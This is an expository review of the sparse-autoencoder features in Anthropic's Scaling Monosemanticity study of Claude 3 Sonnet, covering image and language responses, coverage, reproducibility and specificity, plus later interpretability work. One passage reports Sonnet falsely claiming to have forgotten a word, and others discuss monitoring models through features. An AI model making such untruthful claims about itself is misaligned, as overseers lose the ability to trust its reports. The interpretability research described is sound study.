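More surprisingly, two features for computer security also responded to pictures. The backdoor feature (34M/1385669) responds to text about backdoors in code, which are hidden ways into a system. It also fired on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a concealed USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. The unsafe-code feature (1M/570621) responds to security vulnerabilities in software and also fired on pictures of people bypassing security measures.

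The pictures that activate the backdoor feature have secrecy in common, which suggests that the feature represents something fairly abstract. Visual similarity cannot explain the results, because a hidden camera doesn't look like code or much like jewellery. But a hidden camera is not a backdoor in code, so the label needs some adjustment. The feature may have a broader meaning, such as a concealed means of access or surveillance, or it may represent only backdoors in code and fire on these pictures because they partly match that meaning. Testing the feature on text about hidden cameras could help to decide between the two. If it fires on that text as well, the broader label is probably right for both text and images. If it doesn't, the feature responds to different things in each. The keylogger advertisements are harder to interpret, because advertisements usually contain writing and the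 feature may be responding to that.

The image collection also limits what these examples can show. The researchers selected the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, an online library of free media, and built a tool to find those on which a given feature fires strongly. This is a reasonable way to discover what a feature can respond to, but it doesn't measure how often the feature fires on unrelated pictures or misses relevant ones. The study's specificity scores for individual features come from text alone.

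### Features that fire on almost any picture

Templeton and colleagues ran into a problem when they started from a picture and looked for its strongest features. A certain set of features often fired strongly on many images, regardless of what the images showed. To get around this, they used a second picture as a comparison. They took an image of the Golden Gate Bridge and discarded every feature that was also active on an image of the singer Taylor Swift. These were the top features that remained:

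| Rank | Feature | What it responds to in text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34M/31164353 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 and 3 | 34M/25347244 and 34M/23363748 | Descriptions of places and things in San Francisco, and San Francisco phone numbers |
| 4 | 34M/7417800 | Descriptions of landmarks and nature trails |

This search is better evidence than the selected examples because it began with the picture and could have returned any of the millions of features in the dictionary. The two San Francisco features suggest that Sonnet had recognised the place and activated information associated with it, since a picture of the bridge does not show the city's phone numbers.

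Of the five features that responded most strongly to the word "Bridge" in the text prompt, only the Golden Gate Bridge feature is also in this list. Both lists include a landmark feature, but they are different features. The comparison is rough because only one list is filtered, but the phrase and the picture seem to have activated quite different sets of features.

Templeton and colleagues don't explain why some features fire on almost every image. One possibility is that all image tokens share a component that text tokens lack. Suppose this component contributes 5 to a feature's total and the feature's threshold is 2. Even if the picture's content contributes nothing, the feature's activation will be $5 - 2 = 3$, so it will fire on every picture. Training would not have corrected this, because the dictionary was trained only on text. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and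 colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in models that represent whole images and whole texts in one shared space, with images in one region and texts in another. It is not known whether Sonnet has such a gap.

The filter removes features of this kind. The bridge feature is not one of them, since it did not activate on the picture of Swift. But a picture of a singer is an easy test, which a feature for suspension bridges, or even for outdoor scenes, could also pass. A picture of the Bay Bridge, San Francisco's other large bridge, would have been a much harder test. Templeton and colleagues also don't say how many features they discarded, so it's unclear how much of Sonnet's activity on the Golden Gate Bridge picture had to do with its content.

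### Firing without a shared direction

As with different languages, a feature that fires on both text and pictures of the right thing doesn't prove that Sonnet represents it in the same direction in both. Suppose text about the bridge gives the feature a total of 10, from which it subtracts a threshold of 2, for an activation of 8. A picture of the bridge produces a vector of the same length in another direction. The cosine between the two directions is 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. If the encoder vector points along the text direction, the activation on the picture is

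$$10 \times 0.6 - 2 = 4$$

The feature fires half as strongly on the picture as on text, although the two directions are about 53° apart. Only 36% of the squared length of the picture's vector ($0.6^2$) lies along the text direction, and the rest does not affect the feature. With these numbers, the feature would fire at any cosine above 0.2, or an angle of up to 78°. If all image tokens also shared a component that added 1.5 to the total, a cosine of just over 0.05 would be enough.

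A cosine of 0.6 between the picture and the text would still be far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But whether the two directions are the same or only similar matters for the claim that a feature has one meaning. If Sonnet had one direction for the bridge in text and another for the bridge in pictures, a dictionary trained on both might learn two features. The single feature in the text-only dictionary would then partly reflect the choice of training data.

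Stronger evidence would come from measuring how accurately the dictionary reconstructs image tokens, or from changing a feature on those tokens to see whether the model describes the picture differently. Templeton and colleagues report no separate reconstruction figure for images, and the steering experiments they describe use text prompts. Researchers have since run both tests on open models.

### Two directions for baseball

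Lee and colleagues tested directly whether a concept has the same direction in images and text. They used four models, including OpenAI's CLIP, that turn a whole image or a whole caption into a single vector. For each model they trained one sparse autoencoder on images and another on text, using captioned photographs from the MS-COCO dataset. They matched image features to text features by how closely their activations correlated across pairs of photographs and captions, then measured the distance between the matched features' decoder vectors as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

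If images and text shared a direction for each concept, this distance would be close to zero for well-matched features. Better matches did have smaller distances, but the distances did not cluster near zero even when the correlation was 0.8 or higher. Two features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, which is a cosine of 0.58, almost the same as in the invented example. The distance between two features for policemen was 0.50.

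Lee and colleagues also analyze a simplified autoencoder trained on both images and text. They prove that if it has at least twice as many features as there are concepts, and each concept is rare, it reconstructs the data best by using one feature for a concept's image direction and another for its text direction. With fewer features, it has to merge some directions. The Sonnet dictionary was large, but it was trained only on text, so nothing in its training favored separate features for image directions.

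The experiment does not establish what happens inside Sonnet, because CLIP's vectors are used to compare images with captions, while a chat model's residual stream carries everything the model needs to write its answer. Some of the measured distance may also be noise from training two dictionaries separately, since even dictionaries trained on the same data often differ.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives a related reason to expect a mismatch in the residual stream. Its method takes dictionaries trained on text and continues training them on the activity of a vision-language model. The paper recommends using only text tokens for this further training, because image tokens tend to rotate the features further from their original directions.

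### Text features on image tokens

The later test closest to the Sonnet result is by Kravets and colleagues, who applied dictionaries trained only on text to the image tokens of open models. They connected several vision encoders to two sizes of Gemma 2 and to Llama-3.1-8B, using projectors they trained on about 1.26 million examples. At each layer, they took the three features that activated most strongly on a picture. A language model then judged whether at least one feature's existing label described something visible in the picture. The matching rate is the share of pictures that passed.

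In the early layers of the Gemma models, the dictionaries reconstructed image tokens badly, and many more features fired on image tokens than on text. Image tokens came to resemble text only near the end of the model, though the matching rate rose gradually. In Llama, image tokens never came to resemble text, and the matching rate stayed low throughout. If Sonnet behaved like either family, a dictionary from the middle of the model should have described pictures poorly. The Sonnet features that fired on almost any image may reflect a milder form of the same problem.

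Kravets and colleagues then added the text dictionary's reconstruction error on image tokens to the projector's training loss, which pushed the projector towards vectors that text features could reconstruct. The matching rate roughly tripled on average, and Llama's rose to a level similar to Gemma's. A language model can therefore use image tokens that fit its text features, but ordinary training did not reliably produce such tokens.

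They also tested whether the features had the expected effect. In 100 photographs, they selected the image tokens covering an object. They subtracted a text feature's decoder vector from these tokens to remove the object from the model's description, or added another feature's vector to replace it. The table gives the number of failures with the smaller Gemma model and two of the vision encoders.

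| Vision encoder | Projector training | Failed removals | Failed replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Ordinary | 88 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| DINOv2 | With the added term | 4 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| CLIP | Ordinary | 67 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| CLIP | With the added term | 78 of 100 | 89 of 100 |

With ordinary training, directions from text rarely had the intended effect on image tokens. The added term helped greatly with DINOv2, although about half of the successful removals came with invented details about the scene. It did not help with CLIP, which Kravets and colleagues attribute to the way CLIP spreads information across a picture. The image token on which an object's feature fired most strongly lay inside the object's bounding box 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP. With CLIP, a cat feature might fire on a patch of sofa, for example, so changing the tokens that cover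 the cat would have little effect.

These were small models with frozen language layers. Sonnet was larger, and its language layers may have learned from images directly, which could have made its activity on images more similar to its activity on text. The results show that a dictionary trained on text doesn't automatically work on pictures, so the Sonnet findings may not hold for other models.

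*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports a more favourable result from a preliminary test of a text-trained Gemma dictionary on the vision-language model PaliGemma 2. The features were useful for sorting pictures into categories, such as kinds of flower or Indian dish. However, a classifier can combine many features, so it may work well even if no single feature keeps the meaning it had in text.

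### Counting features that cover both

Other researchers train dictionaries on images and text together. *Line of Sight* (2025) does this to extend Anthropic's finding to open models. Such dictionaries can't show whether a feature learned from text alone also responds to pictures, but they can give an idea of how common shared features are when a dictionary could have learned separate ones for images and text.

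Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined the first 5,000 of the 131,072 features in a dictionary trained on LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each feature, they collected the five pictures and the five texts with the highest average activations. They then had a larger model describe what the pictures had in common and, separately, what the texts had in common. If it succeeded both times and the descriptions were similar enough, they classed the feature as multimodal.

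They found 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones, for concepts such as kayaking and breakfast food. Less than 5% of the features they could describe were multimodal. The multimodal count depends heavily on how similar the two descriptions have to be. Of the 249 features in this comparison, 223 counted as multimodal at a similarity threshold of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9.

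The method may also make features look more multimodal than they are. The texts were questions and answers about the pictures, and the model that wrote the descriptions always received each picture and its matching text together. Either fact could make the two descriptions more alike. On the other hand, a feature whose five strongest pictures have nothing obvious in common could still respond to its concept in other pictures.

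*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports an exploratory experiment that suggests more sharing between images and text. In LLaVA 1.5, the researchers compared the 1% of features most active on images of one kind of object with the 1% most active on text about the same kind, and found a consistent overlap for most of the kinds they examined. This is a much looser test than checking whether a single feature means the same thing in both, since 1% of a dictionary can be hundreds of features.

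Liao and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on both image and text tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then scored each feature by how similar the inputs that activated it were. At layer 15, the average score was 0.869 for text but only 0.492 for images. For instance, one feature that seemed to represent a park bench also fired on grass. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because pictures and passages of text differ in how similar they are to begin with. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a feature with a clear meaning in text can respond to a mixture of things in pictures. The specificity scores for the Golden Gate Bridge feature come from text, so they don't show how specific the feature is on images.

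### Faces drawn in text

Anthropic studied shared features again in October 2025, using drawings made entirely of text. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) used ASCII art, which arranges typed characters into a picture, and SVG, code that describes shapes by their coordinates. They studied Claude models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 with sparse autoencoders trained on a middle layer. They removed any comments that could have revealed what the drawings showed.

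One feature in Haiku 3.5 fired on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the "@" signs that served as eyes in an ASCII face, and on the circles that served as eyes in an SVG face. It fired on the "@" signs only if the top of a head came first, and on the SVG eyes only if the circle for the face came first. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face, the feature stopped firing.

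The features could also fire on the wrong part of a drawing. When the researchers edited an SVG drawing of a dog by moving the lines of code for the mouth away from those for the eyes, a feature for mouths fired most strongly on the dog's red collar. Apparently these features depend on what the model takes a shape to represent, not just on the characters in the code.

Features found in ordinary sentences also affected what the model drew. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to draw a face similar to a smiling one and turned down a feature for saying "smile", the model drew a frown. Turning up a feature for saying "cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. As in the experiments with French and Chinese, changing the output by adjusting a feature is stronger evidence of a shared meaning than only observing that the feature fires.

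The results come from informal research notes. The model received the drawings as text, not through a vision encoder, and the dictionaries' training data may have included similar code. These results support one part of the explanation for the Sonnet result, which is that by the middle of a Claude model, very different descriptions of the same thing can activate the same feature. They don't show that this also happens with image tokens, where Kravets and colleagues found the mismatch.

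### How far are pictures from the training data?

Templeton and colleagues also consider the response to images relevant to safety. They hope interpretability can help establish whether a model that seems safe in training will remain safe in use. This requires features to keep their meaning on inputs unlike the dictionary's training data. They describe images as in some sense "dramatically" different from that data and see the features' success on them as cause for optimism, though they call the observation very preliminary.

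How much optimism the dictionary's response to pictures justifies depends on what Sonnet had already done with them. The autoencoder never receives pixels, only Sonnet's activity halfway through the model, and Sonnet had learned to handle images. If its earlier layers had already turned a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge into activity close to that for text about the bridge, the input was not very unusual for the dictionary, and the success is stronger evidence about Sonnet than about the method. If the activity was still very different, the features did generalise to unfamiliar input. But in that case one would also expect partial overlaps and features that fire on almost anything, and the researchers did find features that fire this broadly.

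Anyone using such features to monitor a model would also need to know their error rates. To detect hidden surveillance devices with the backdoor feature, for example, they would need to know how often it fires on ordinary cameras and jewellery, and they can't estimate that from a hand-picked set of images.

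## Which people, places and abstract ideas have features?

The Sonnet dictionaries contain features for famous people, countries and cities, and for abstract ideas such as bugs in code and dilemmas. Whether a person or place has its own feature depends largely on how often the training text mentions it. Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet can list them all. There is no comparable percentage for abstract ideas. The evidence for them consists of individual features, of which the one for code errors is the best tested. All of these features are selected examples, and work on other models suggests that a second dictionary, trained the same way from a different random start, would lack many of the features in the first.

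### People and countries

The paper's features for people include ones for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, the pilot Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, the chemist whose X-ray images helped to reveal the structure of DNA. These features fire on the person's name, descriptions of the person and relevant history. The passages that most strongly activate the Earhart feature include one about her disappearance in 1937, and those for the Franklin feature include a remark that Watson and Crick probably stole her research.

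Templeton and colleagues report that the features for countries such as Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland each activate strongly only on references to their own country, and that many fire when a text describes the country without repeating its name. The Belgium feature's top passages mention waffles, the Dutch-speaking north and the 500 days the country spent without a government.

But most of these passages also contain the name. A language model carries information forward from earlier tokens, so once Belgium has appeared in a text, the feature can stay active through a sentence about waffles. A test of whether the feature responds to a description alone would need passages that leave out the country's name.

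Anthropic's announcement goes further than the paper. It lists San Francisco, Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls as examples of what the features represent, and then describes such features as multimodal and multilingual. The examples in the paper support this to very different degrees:

| Features | Other human languages | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | Yes, six | Yes |
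| The word "bridge"; names of bridges | Yes, both | None shown |
| San Francisco (two features); landmarks and nature trails | None shown | Yes, all three |
| Brain sciences; monuments; transit infrastructure | None shown | Yes, all three |
| Unsafe code; backdoors | None shown | Yes, both |
| The five people | None shown | None shown |
| The four countries | None shown | None shown |

In total, three features have evidence from other languages and nine have evidence from pictures. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the only one with both, and the only one the announcement uses as an illustration. San Francisco is the only one of the announcement's five examples with any support in the table, because two features for the city fired on a picture of the bridge.

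The published evidence for calling features of people and countries multilingual and multimodal comes from the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The Rosalind Franklin feature may well respond to her name in Russian or to her photograph. Later results on Claude 3.5 Haiku make the Russian case plausible, and Anthropic may have run checks that it did not publish.

Templeton and colleagues have better evidence that Sonnet uses its features for people. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which it should complete with "Sacramento". They then set each active feature to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, his team.

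When the prompt was about the team's biggest rival instead, the model answered "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. The features with large effects were therefore the ones relevant to each question, and they had those effects without being artificially boosted. Activation strength was a poor guide to importance, since the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation across the first prompt and the California feature 97th.

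The researchers call this example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared "Sacramento" with other wrong answers, they sometimes found features broadly related to trivia questions or geography. On some other prompts, the important features mostly represented the wording of the input or the output, with no interesting intermediate steps. They suspect that in those cases the model does the relevant computation before or after the middle layer.

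### A feature for errors in code

The meaning of an abstract feature is harder to determine, because several descriptions usually fit the passages on which it fires. The code error feature (1M/1013764) is the paper's best example of how to choose between them. Templeton and colleagues began with a short Python function that should add its two arguments, `left` and `right`, but the line that adds them misspells the second as `rihgt`. The feature fires almost continuously from the misspelling onwards.

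A feature for Python mistakes would do the same, and so would a feature for typing errors. The team therefore tried inputs on which these explanations make different predictions:

| Input | Does it fire? | Explanation this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelt variable in C and Scheme | Yes | It represents errors in Python only |
| "turn rihgt" in an English request for directions | No | It represents typing errors in general |
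| Division by zero in Python | Yes | It represents typing errors in code |
| A call that asks a function to repeat a message −1 times | Yes | It represents typing errors in code |

In the text searched for examples, the feature also fired on code that overflowed an array, added a string to a number, wrote to a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing) or asserted something false, such as `1==2`. The researchers conclude that it represents a broad variety of code errors, but not necessarily all of them, because they suspect that many other features represent specific kinds.

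The tests don't rule out that the feature represents code that is about to fail when it runs, rather than code with a mistake in it. The feature fires on programs that exit with an error code, which a program can do deliberately. The array overflows are slight evidence against this alternative, because C often lets them pass without any message. Testing a function called `add` that subtracts its arguments would help to decide, since it is wrong but runs without failing. The paper also doesn't report how often the feature fires on correct code or how often it misses a bug.

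Templeton and colleagues then clamped the feature, fixing its activation at a chosen value while the model ran. With the feature at three times its maximum activation and correct code in the prompt, Sonnet invented an error message to the effect that Python could not add two integers. With the feature at minus five times the maximum and the misspelt variable in the prompt, Sonnet ignored the bug and gave 3 as the result of adding 1 and 2. When the prompt also ended with `>>>`, which marks a new line of input, Sonnet rewrote the function with the spelling corrected, though this last result depended on the details of the prompt.

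Steering the feature in the two directions produces opposite effects, and both fit the label. A feature that simply disrupted the model's handling of code could have produced the nonsensical error message, but would be unlikely to produce the right sum from faulty code. For comparison, the team tried steering with a vector computed from a few example prompts, by subtracting the model's average activity on prompts without the concept from its average activity on prompts with it. They could not get useful results for code errors this way at any strength they tried.

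Another feature in the small dictionary (1M/697189) represents addition. It fires on the function name `bar` when the code defines `bar` to add its arguments, but not when `bar` multiplies them. It also fires when `bar` only calls another function that adds. The name is the same in every case, so the feature must depend on what the function does. With the feature clamped to five times its maximum, Sonnet gave 3, the sum of 1 and 2, as the output of a function that multiplied them.

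Some features respond to both an abstract idea and instances of it. The unsafe-code feature fires on discussions of security vulnerabilities and on actual vulnerable code. As with the response to pictures, Templeton and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism about safety, because a dictionary trained on text that only discusses a danger might still detect real cases. But the same breadth could cause false alarms if someone uses the feature to detect unsafe code, since it would presumably fire whether a model writes a vulnerability or warns a programmer about one. The researchers make a similar point about lying, distinguishing between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying.

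### What lies near the bridge and near inner conflict

Templeton and colleagues also mapped how close features are to each other, using the cosine between their decoder vectors. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge, are close to the feature for the bridge. Anthropic's announcement also lists nearby features for the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist regions unrelated to California, such as the Médoc in France and the Isle of Skye, are further still.

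The maps also show how the dictionaries change with size. One San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary, each with a narrower meaning. The researchers call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also add concepts missing from smaller ones. For example, the 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and the team found no counterpart to this group in the 1M dictionary.

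The inner-conflict feature (1M/284095) fires on passages about dilemmas, such as one about a man in "a terrible quandary". The features around it vary in theme by area but do not form clean clusters. Features for balancing tradeoffs are near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, while features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are further away. The announcement also lists nearby features for relationship breakups, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22".

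These maps give the labels some independent support. The labels are based on the text on which features fire, which depends on their encoder vectors, while the positions come from the decoder vectors. If the labels were mostly wrong, features with related labels would not repeatedly appear near each other. But nearby features do not always represent similar concepts. The map around an immunology feature includes a separate group for legal and social immunity, which shares little with the medical kind besides the word.

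The maps also don't show where one meaning ends and the next begins. A bridge feature surrounded by features for Alcatraz and the Presidio could easily respond a little to those places too. A narrower feature is not necessarily a more natural one, since there is no obvious reason to treat San Francisco as one concept rather than two or eleven.

The team found the inner-conflict feature while studying a kind of untruthfulness. They asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although its design makes this impossible. The feature was active just before the reply. When they clamped the feature to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. The team sees it as an advantage of learning without labels that the method can find features they would not necessarily have thought to look for.

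The experiment is less informative about the feature's meaning. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also made Sonnet answer truthfully. One would expect an honest reply from the honesty feature, but it does not follow directly from a feature for dilemmas. Someone who saw only the steered reply could not have guessed the label "inner conflict".

### Missing boroughs and rare elements

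To find out which concepts lack features, Templeton and colleagues needed lists of concepts compiled independently of the dictionary. For each item on a list, they gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five features that were most active on the final token. Sonnet then described what each feature fires on, and a person judged whether any description singled out the item, or some part of it, as the most important thing. A description such as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely would.

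By this test, the largest dictionary had features for about 60% of London's 32 boroughs. Roughly 13 were missing, even though Sonnet could list all 32 and name dozens of streets in many areas. The true number missing could be lower, because a borough's feature might have ranked sixth or had a poor description.

The dictionary may still represent a concept that lacks its own feature through a combination of other features. In the paper's example, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York State could together specify New York City. This is awkward for the idea that each concept has one feature, because some concepts would exist only as combinations despite being as definite as those with their own feature.

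The team next looked at what determines whether a concept has a feature. They took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data. The count was crude and included, for example, uses of "lead" as a verb. Still, elements that appeared often in the text almost always had features, and those that appeared rarely did not.

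The frequency needed was similar in all four categories, and it fell as the dictionaries grew. If $N$ is the number of live features, meaning those that are not dead, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{N}$$

This means slightly less than one mention in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary, which has about 12 million live features, and slightly less than one in a million for the smallest, which has about 1 million. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

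The team speculates that this may be connected to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the top one. If training picks up concepts roughly in order of frequency, the millionth feature would represent something ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. The dictionary's training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so the team could not tell which data mattered. A rare element might lack a feature because it appeared too rarely in the dictionary's training text, or because Sonnet never learned to represent it distinctly.

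By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features, about 85 times as many as the largest one has. The researchers expect training data to grow in proportion to the number of features, and the compute needed depends on the product of the two. If the share of dead features stayed the same, compute would rise by a factor of about $85^2$, or more than 7,000. Even a dictionary of that size might be incomplete, since the researchers think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature.

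None of this measures coverage of abstract ideas. One can count how often a text mentions lithium, but not how often it involves a dilemma, and no list of abstract ideas exists to check a dictionary against. A board game comes closer to providing such a list, because its rules define every fact about a position. Templeton and colleagues cite Robert Aizi's work on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. His sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features that describe the state of the board.

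### Would the same features turn up again?

If a dictionary recovers concepts that Sonnet really uses, another dictionary trained on the same model should contain most of them too, perhaps split into narrower features. Aizi checked this for safety-related features. The paper's appendix lists 22 from the smallest dictionary, and he counted 7 that recur in the largest.

The appendix has examples of both outcomes. It lists one feature for biological weapons from the small dictionary and several from the large one, as we would expect if features split. But all five features under "situational awareness", including one for suddenly feeling uneasy about a situation, come from the small dictionary. This may only reflect where the researchers looked. Twenty-two hand-picked features are also too few to estimate a rate for the whole dictionary, and when one feature splits into several, whether it has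 recurred is a matter of judgement.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained dictionaries that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. When they trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between different starts. They found the same problem in several layers of three models. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, but not a complete or universal list of the features the model uses.

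The figure probably overstates the problem for Sonnet. Dictionaries trained with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, as Anthropic's was, were more stable than those that keep only the largest activations. Clear features also tend to recur, and those for the Golden Gate Bridge and Albert Einstein are among the clearest. The stability of the other features is unknown because Anthropic has not published a second Sonnet dictionary of the same size. Templeton and colleagues warn that some results might change if a dictionary grouped fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty differently, though they had seen no evidence of this.

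When the study appeared in May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, wrote that it relied on illustrative examples and cherry-picked demonstrations. He thought these had scientific value but did not show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other methods at finding and fixing problems in models.

Templeton and colleagues concede much of the first charge. They write that they chose the features in their main specificity test for their straightforward interpretations, and that these features are not meant to represent the rest. They present their categories of features as "providing a flavor" of the dictionaries. They also say that their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

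The paper also contains evidence that does not depend on picking successes. The frequency analysis covered hundreds of concepts and reported those without features, and a separate comparison used randomly chosen features and neurons. The charge of cherry-picking therefore applies mainly to the abstract features. The paper has no equivalent of the borough test for dilemmas, secrecy or bias, so a reader cannot tell how many equally plausible ideas the team searched for without success. Casper's complaint about usefulness is harder to answer from the paper, because the team had not rigorously compared its features with other steering methods.

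### The team's priorities in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats a full account of a model's mechanisms as its main goal. Jack Lindsey, who also worked on the 2024 study, described the change in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. The team had historically aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how these work together, but over the previous year it had moved substantially towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

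His reasons have more to do with urgency than with missing features. Models have behaved in unwanted ways that the team needs to investigate, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

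One newer method doesn't use a fixed list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and another to rebuild the activity from the description. The description could in principle name any London borough, however rarely it is mentioned, because it can use any words the model knows. But the training rewards only accurate rebuilding and does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so researchers still have to check them by other means.

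## How often does the Golden Gate Bridge feature fire on something else?

When the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires strongly, the text is almost always about the bridge. But most of its firings appear to be weak, and by Anthropic's scores the typical firing is on text unrelated to the bridge. How much this matters depends on what weak firings do in the model, which is still unclear. Anthropic did not measure how often the feature fails to fire on the bridge, and later studies of other models found that even features with a clear meaning can miss many of the cases they should fire on. The feature's responses to several languages and to pictures don't show that it is specific to the bridge, because a feature for San Francisco landmarks in general could respond to the same sentences and pictures.

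### A score from 0 to 3

No fixed rule can identify text about the Golden Gate Bridge, as one could for Arabic script, so Templeton and colleagues asked another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to judge. From the dictionary's training text, they took roughly 1,000 firings of each of the four features they examined in detail, including those for the bridge and transit infrastructure. Opus compared the text around each firing with a proposed description of the feature and gave it a score:

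| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a part away from the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the words near it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The researchers checked some examples by hand, then plotted Opus's relevance scores against how strongly each feature fired. Strong firings of all four features closely matched their descriptions. The bridge feature's strongest firings were essentially all on references to the bridge. Its weaker firings were on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments, as well as text that Opus scored as irrelevant.

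The other three features also become less specific as they fire more weakly. The transit feature fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. It sometimes fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

These scores depend on the description as well as the feature. A passage about Alcatraz might score 1 if the description is "the Golden Gate Bridge" and 3 if it is "San Francisco landmarks". Vague descriptions therefore tend to score higher than precise ones, which is a drawback in a test meant to show that a feature has one particular meaning. "The Golden Gate Bridge" is a very precise description, so the high scores for strong firings are impressive.

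### Naming a feature after its strongest examples

Shortly after the study appeared, Robert Aizi (2024) objected to the feature's name in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. He accepted that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations, but pointed out that Opus had scored the median passage where it is active as irrelevant to the bridge. He compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes what water can do in extreme cases but not what it generally is.

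Aizi estimated that less than 10% of the feature's firings are strong enough to justify its name. He read this figure off Anthropic's graph by eye, and the paper's text gives no exact share. The claim about the median needs less precision, since it only requires that more than half of the firings score 0.

Aizi also argued that the paper's presentation makes the weak firings easy to overlook. Anthropic's feature browser, for instance, shows samples from evenly spaced intervals of activation. Suppose a feature's activation ranges from 0 to 10 and 90% of its firings are below 1. If the browser takes one sample from each of ten intervals, nine of the ten samples come from the strongest 10% of firings. If each sample covered a tenth of the firings, nine of the ten would come from the weak ones. He suggested that the browser should at least state what share of the firings each sample represents.

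The objection matters little for steering, because the researcher sets the feature to a very high value, where its meaning is clearest. It matters more for monitoring. In Aizi's example, shutting down an AI system whenever its code error feature fires too much would cause many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

### What the weak firings could be

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for weak firings. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. On this view, a weak firing on an unrelated passage need not be a mistake, just as a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain on each of twenty days isn't wrong about the nineteen that stay dry. Alternatively, the feature might fire strongly on central examples of its concept and weakly on related things, such as San Francisco's other landmarks.

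Both explanations are compatible with the feature having a single meaning, but neither fits every case. Relatedness can explain why the feature fires weakly on Alcatraz, but not why it would fire on a passage that has nothing to do with the bridge. Confidence could explain that firing only if the passage contained a slight hint of the bridge.

The remaining explanations involve some error. The autoencoder may fail to separate features cleanly, or the researchers' description may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations. Interference from an unrelated concept could also make the feature fire. For example, a passage about the bridge might give the feature a total of 30, minus a threshold of 2, for an activation of 28. If a passage that has nothing to do with the bridge contains another concept with a strength of 30, and that concept's direction overlaps with the feature's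 encoder vector by only 0.1, the total is 3 and the feature fires weakly, with an activation of 1.

If weak firings were mostly interference of this kind, the passages that cause them would probably have little in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, using features from the small model SmolLM2. They sorted each feature's firings by strength into ten equal groups. A language model then received four passages from one group and a fifth on which the feature did not fire, and had to find the odd one out. Its success rate was up to 20 percentage points lower for weak firings than for strong ones, but still well above the 20% expected from guessing. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% even in the weakest groups.

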